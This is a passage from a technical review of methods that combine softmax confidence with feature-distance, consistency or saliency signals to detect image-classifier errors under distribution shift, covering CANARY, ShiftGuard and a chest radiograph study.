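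The results for SURE+ are mixed, although the paper concludes that every component helps. With MSP alone on far-OOD images, the new method for finding flat minima raised DS-AURC, where lower is better, from 355.6 to 368.0. Adding the texture blends then cut it to 314.0.

SURE+ also improved a large transformer, DINOv3 ViT-L/16, fine-tuned on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 86.9% to 88.5%, and DS-AURC with MSP alone fell from 168.3 to 156.0 on near-OOD images and from 48.1 to 38.1 on far-OOD images. However, a simpler recipe achieved the best near-OOD DS-AURC, 139.8, by using the Mahalanobis method after training with PixMix, the blending method behind SURE+'s texture images. The best pairing with SURE+ gave 144.7.

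### CANARY

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, looked for the part of the activations that tells a detector something MSP does not. On a ViT-B/16, distance scores worked much better when they compared an image with its predicted class instead of with all classes, by 5.6 AUROC points on average. Once Shin and Kim combined the scores with MSP, that advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. They conclude that MSP already reflects how well an image fits one class compared with the others. Their detector, CANARY, therefore removes the main directions of variation and uses what is left:

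1. It collects the penultimate activations of correctly classified training images and removes the 512 directions in which they vary most. The remainder is the residual.
2. For a new image, it measures the distance from the image's residual to the 100th nearest one among training images of the predicted class.
3. It converts MSP and this distance into percentiles among correctly classified validation images. Call them m and r, with low values for low confidence and for large distance.
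4. It combines them with a weight w.

CANARY score = w · ln(m) + (1 − w) · ln(r)

Shin and Kim choose w by maximising AUROC for detecting errors on clean validation images, so they need labels but no outliers or altered images. Suppose an image has a median MSP and a larger distance than 99% of the validation images. With w at 0.95, it ranks the same as an image with a median distance and an MSP at the 41st percentile. With w at 0.70, the equivalent MSP is at the 9th percentile.

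The main tests use five classifiers, each on 77 sets of altered or unusual images from ImageNet classes. Seventy-five sets contain images with corruptions such as noise and blur. The other two are ImageNet-A, which contains hard natural photographs, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions. All the images belong to known classes, so the tests measure error detection under covariate shift, not detection of new classes.

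CANARY matched or beat MSP in 382 of the 385 settings on AURC, after subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking. On AUROC, it did so in 379, and its largest loss was 0.02 points. The table shows the average gains in percent.

| Classifier | MSP's AUROC on clean images | w | MSP's AUROC on shifted images | CANARY's AUROC on shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 87.8 | 0.95 | 85.37 | 85.45 |
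| ResNet-50 | 87.6 | 0.95 | 83.89 | 84.01 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.1 | 0.80 | 85.31 | 85.76 |
| Swin-B | 86.1 | 0.80 | 82.98 | 83.77 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 84.8 | 0.70 | 83.18 | 84.06 |

The gains run from 0.08 to 0.88 points. The count of 382 makes them sound more impressive than they are, because it includes even the smallest improvements. The settings are also far from independent, since 375 of them use corrupted copies of the same photographs. Gains were larger on natural shifts. For EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R, AUROC rose from 81.3% to 84.1%.

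CANARY helps least where MSP is already good. Shin and Kim tested this on two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in fine-tuning. CANARY improved the version with the better MSP by 0.08 points and the other by 0.42. They attribute the difference to MSP quality, although fine-tuning may also have changed how informative the residuals were.

Feature scores are less consistent when used alone. On ObjectNet, a separate collection of everyday objects, relative Mahalanobis detected Swin-B's errors with an AUROC of 82.2%, ahead of CANARY (80.9%) and MSP (79.4%). But it averaged 50.4%, about the same as guessing, on ViT-B/16 over the 77 shifted sets.

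SIRC fell between these extremes. With a residual as its second score, it matched or beat MSP on AURC in 289 of the 385 settings, but its largest AUROC loss was 3.9 points. It narrowly beat CANARY on average with ResNet-50 and did worse than MSP with ViT-B/16. SIRC applies the same formula to every network, whereas CANARY can give MSP nearly all the weight when the residual is uninformative.

### When adding distance makes error detection worse

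*ShiftGuard*, a study of one ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images, shows that adding a second score to softmax confidence can substantially worsen results. The second score measures how far an image's activations are from the average for the predicted class, after rescaling each neuron. A logistic regression, fitted to 1,000 labelled images, combined the two scores into a probability that the prediction was wrong.

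| Score | AUROC for errors | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted predictions |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 92.3% | 8 |
| Entropy | 92.3% | 8 |
| Distance | 82.2% | 48 |
| MSP and entropy | 92.4% | 8 |
| MSP, entropy and distance | 88.1% | 34 |

Adding distance lowered performance by 4.2 points. When the study resampled the test images, the 95% interval for the drop was 3.5 to 4.9 points, so the choice of test images doesn't explain the drop. However, the study has only one training run, and another might give a different result.

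The study then fixed thresholds in advance, taking 21 candidates for each score from separate data. It kept a candidate only if calibration images showed, with 95% confidence across all candidates, that the error rate was below 5%. With 1,000 calibration images, the entropy threshold accepted 84.8% of test images and the threshold for the three-score combination accepted 80.6%. With 250 calibration images, the entropy threshold still accepted 70.8%, but no threshold for the combination met the requirement.

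One explanation, which *ShiftGuard* proposes but does not test, is that the regression handles confident predictions badly. MSP averaged 98.1% with a standard deviation of 7.4 points, so the step from 99% to 99.9% is about 0.12 standard deviations. That step may help considerably in identifying wrong answers, but an ordinary variation in distance can outweigh it. The results fit this explanation, because the combination did worse mainly among the most trusted predictions. When the system accepted 90% of images, the combination let through 286 errors, compared with 281 for entropy.

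CANARY differs in ways that could protect it: its percentiles spread out the crowded confident predictions, and its weight is chosen for ranking rather than for predicting probabilities. It also uses a different distance. Shin and Kim's tests of kernel PCA suggest that both the combining rule and the familiarity score matter. Kernel PCA scores an image by the error in reconstructing its activations from the main directions of variation. Combining this score with MSP by CANARY's formula gave worse results than MSP alone in six of eight cases, by up to 2.7 points. With kernel PCA's own rule, which multiplies the two scores, the loss was 5.6 to 10.6 points on all four networks.

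### When the relationship changes

A rule for combining scores can also fail because the data change. Kalita and Singh tested how much perturbation consistency, the share of predictions that stay the same after small changes to the image, adds to softmax confidence (MSP). On clean images, adding it to MSP and the gap between the top two logits changed AUROC by 0.1 points.

On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, fitting the combination to labelled images with the same corruption gave a gain of 13 points. Noise inflates the classifier's confidence, and a mild blur removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring was probably caused by the noise. The gain fell to 0.9 points when the combination was fitted to clean images, and to 0.2 when it was fitted to other families of corruption. It was 6.7 points when the images used for fitting included other kinds of noise.

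Averaging a network's confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of an image uses extra computation to improve the confidence estimate instead of adding a different kind of evidence. In one test, on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, averaging worked better than checking for agreement. It detected errors with an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 92.0% for MSP. Across 13 ImageNet-pretrained models, it did no better than MSP.

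Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used a different second signal, based on saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on radiographs from one American hospital and fitted a combination of this measure and the model's confidence there. They then applied the combination at a second American site and at two hospitals in Vietnam.

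For findings that the models reported as present, the table shows how many AUROC points the saliency measure added to the detection of errors.

| Model | Training hospital | Second American site | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | +0.22 | −0.87 | −2.33 |
| Transformer | +0.02 | +0.48 | +0.17 |

The 95% intervals rule out a gain of more than 1.1 points anywhere. At the training hospital, the convolutional network's predictions with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often, after adjusting for confidence. In Vietnam they were right more often, so the weight learned at the training hospital had the wrong sign there. Refitting the combination with Vietnamese labels reversed the sign, but the 0.9-point improvement could have been due to chance.

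This case also limits what we can predict from CANARY's pattern. Confidence detected these errors with an AUROC of only about 61% to 69%, which left far more room for improvement than on ImageNet, but adding the second signal still did not improve detection. Chapagai and colleagues did report gains of 2.4 to 5.2 points for findings that the models had missed, at three of the four combinations of model and new site, but only after refitting with labels from that site.
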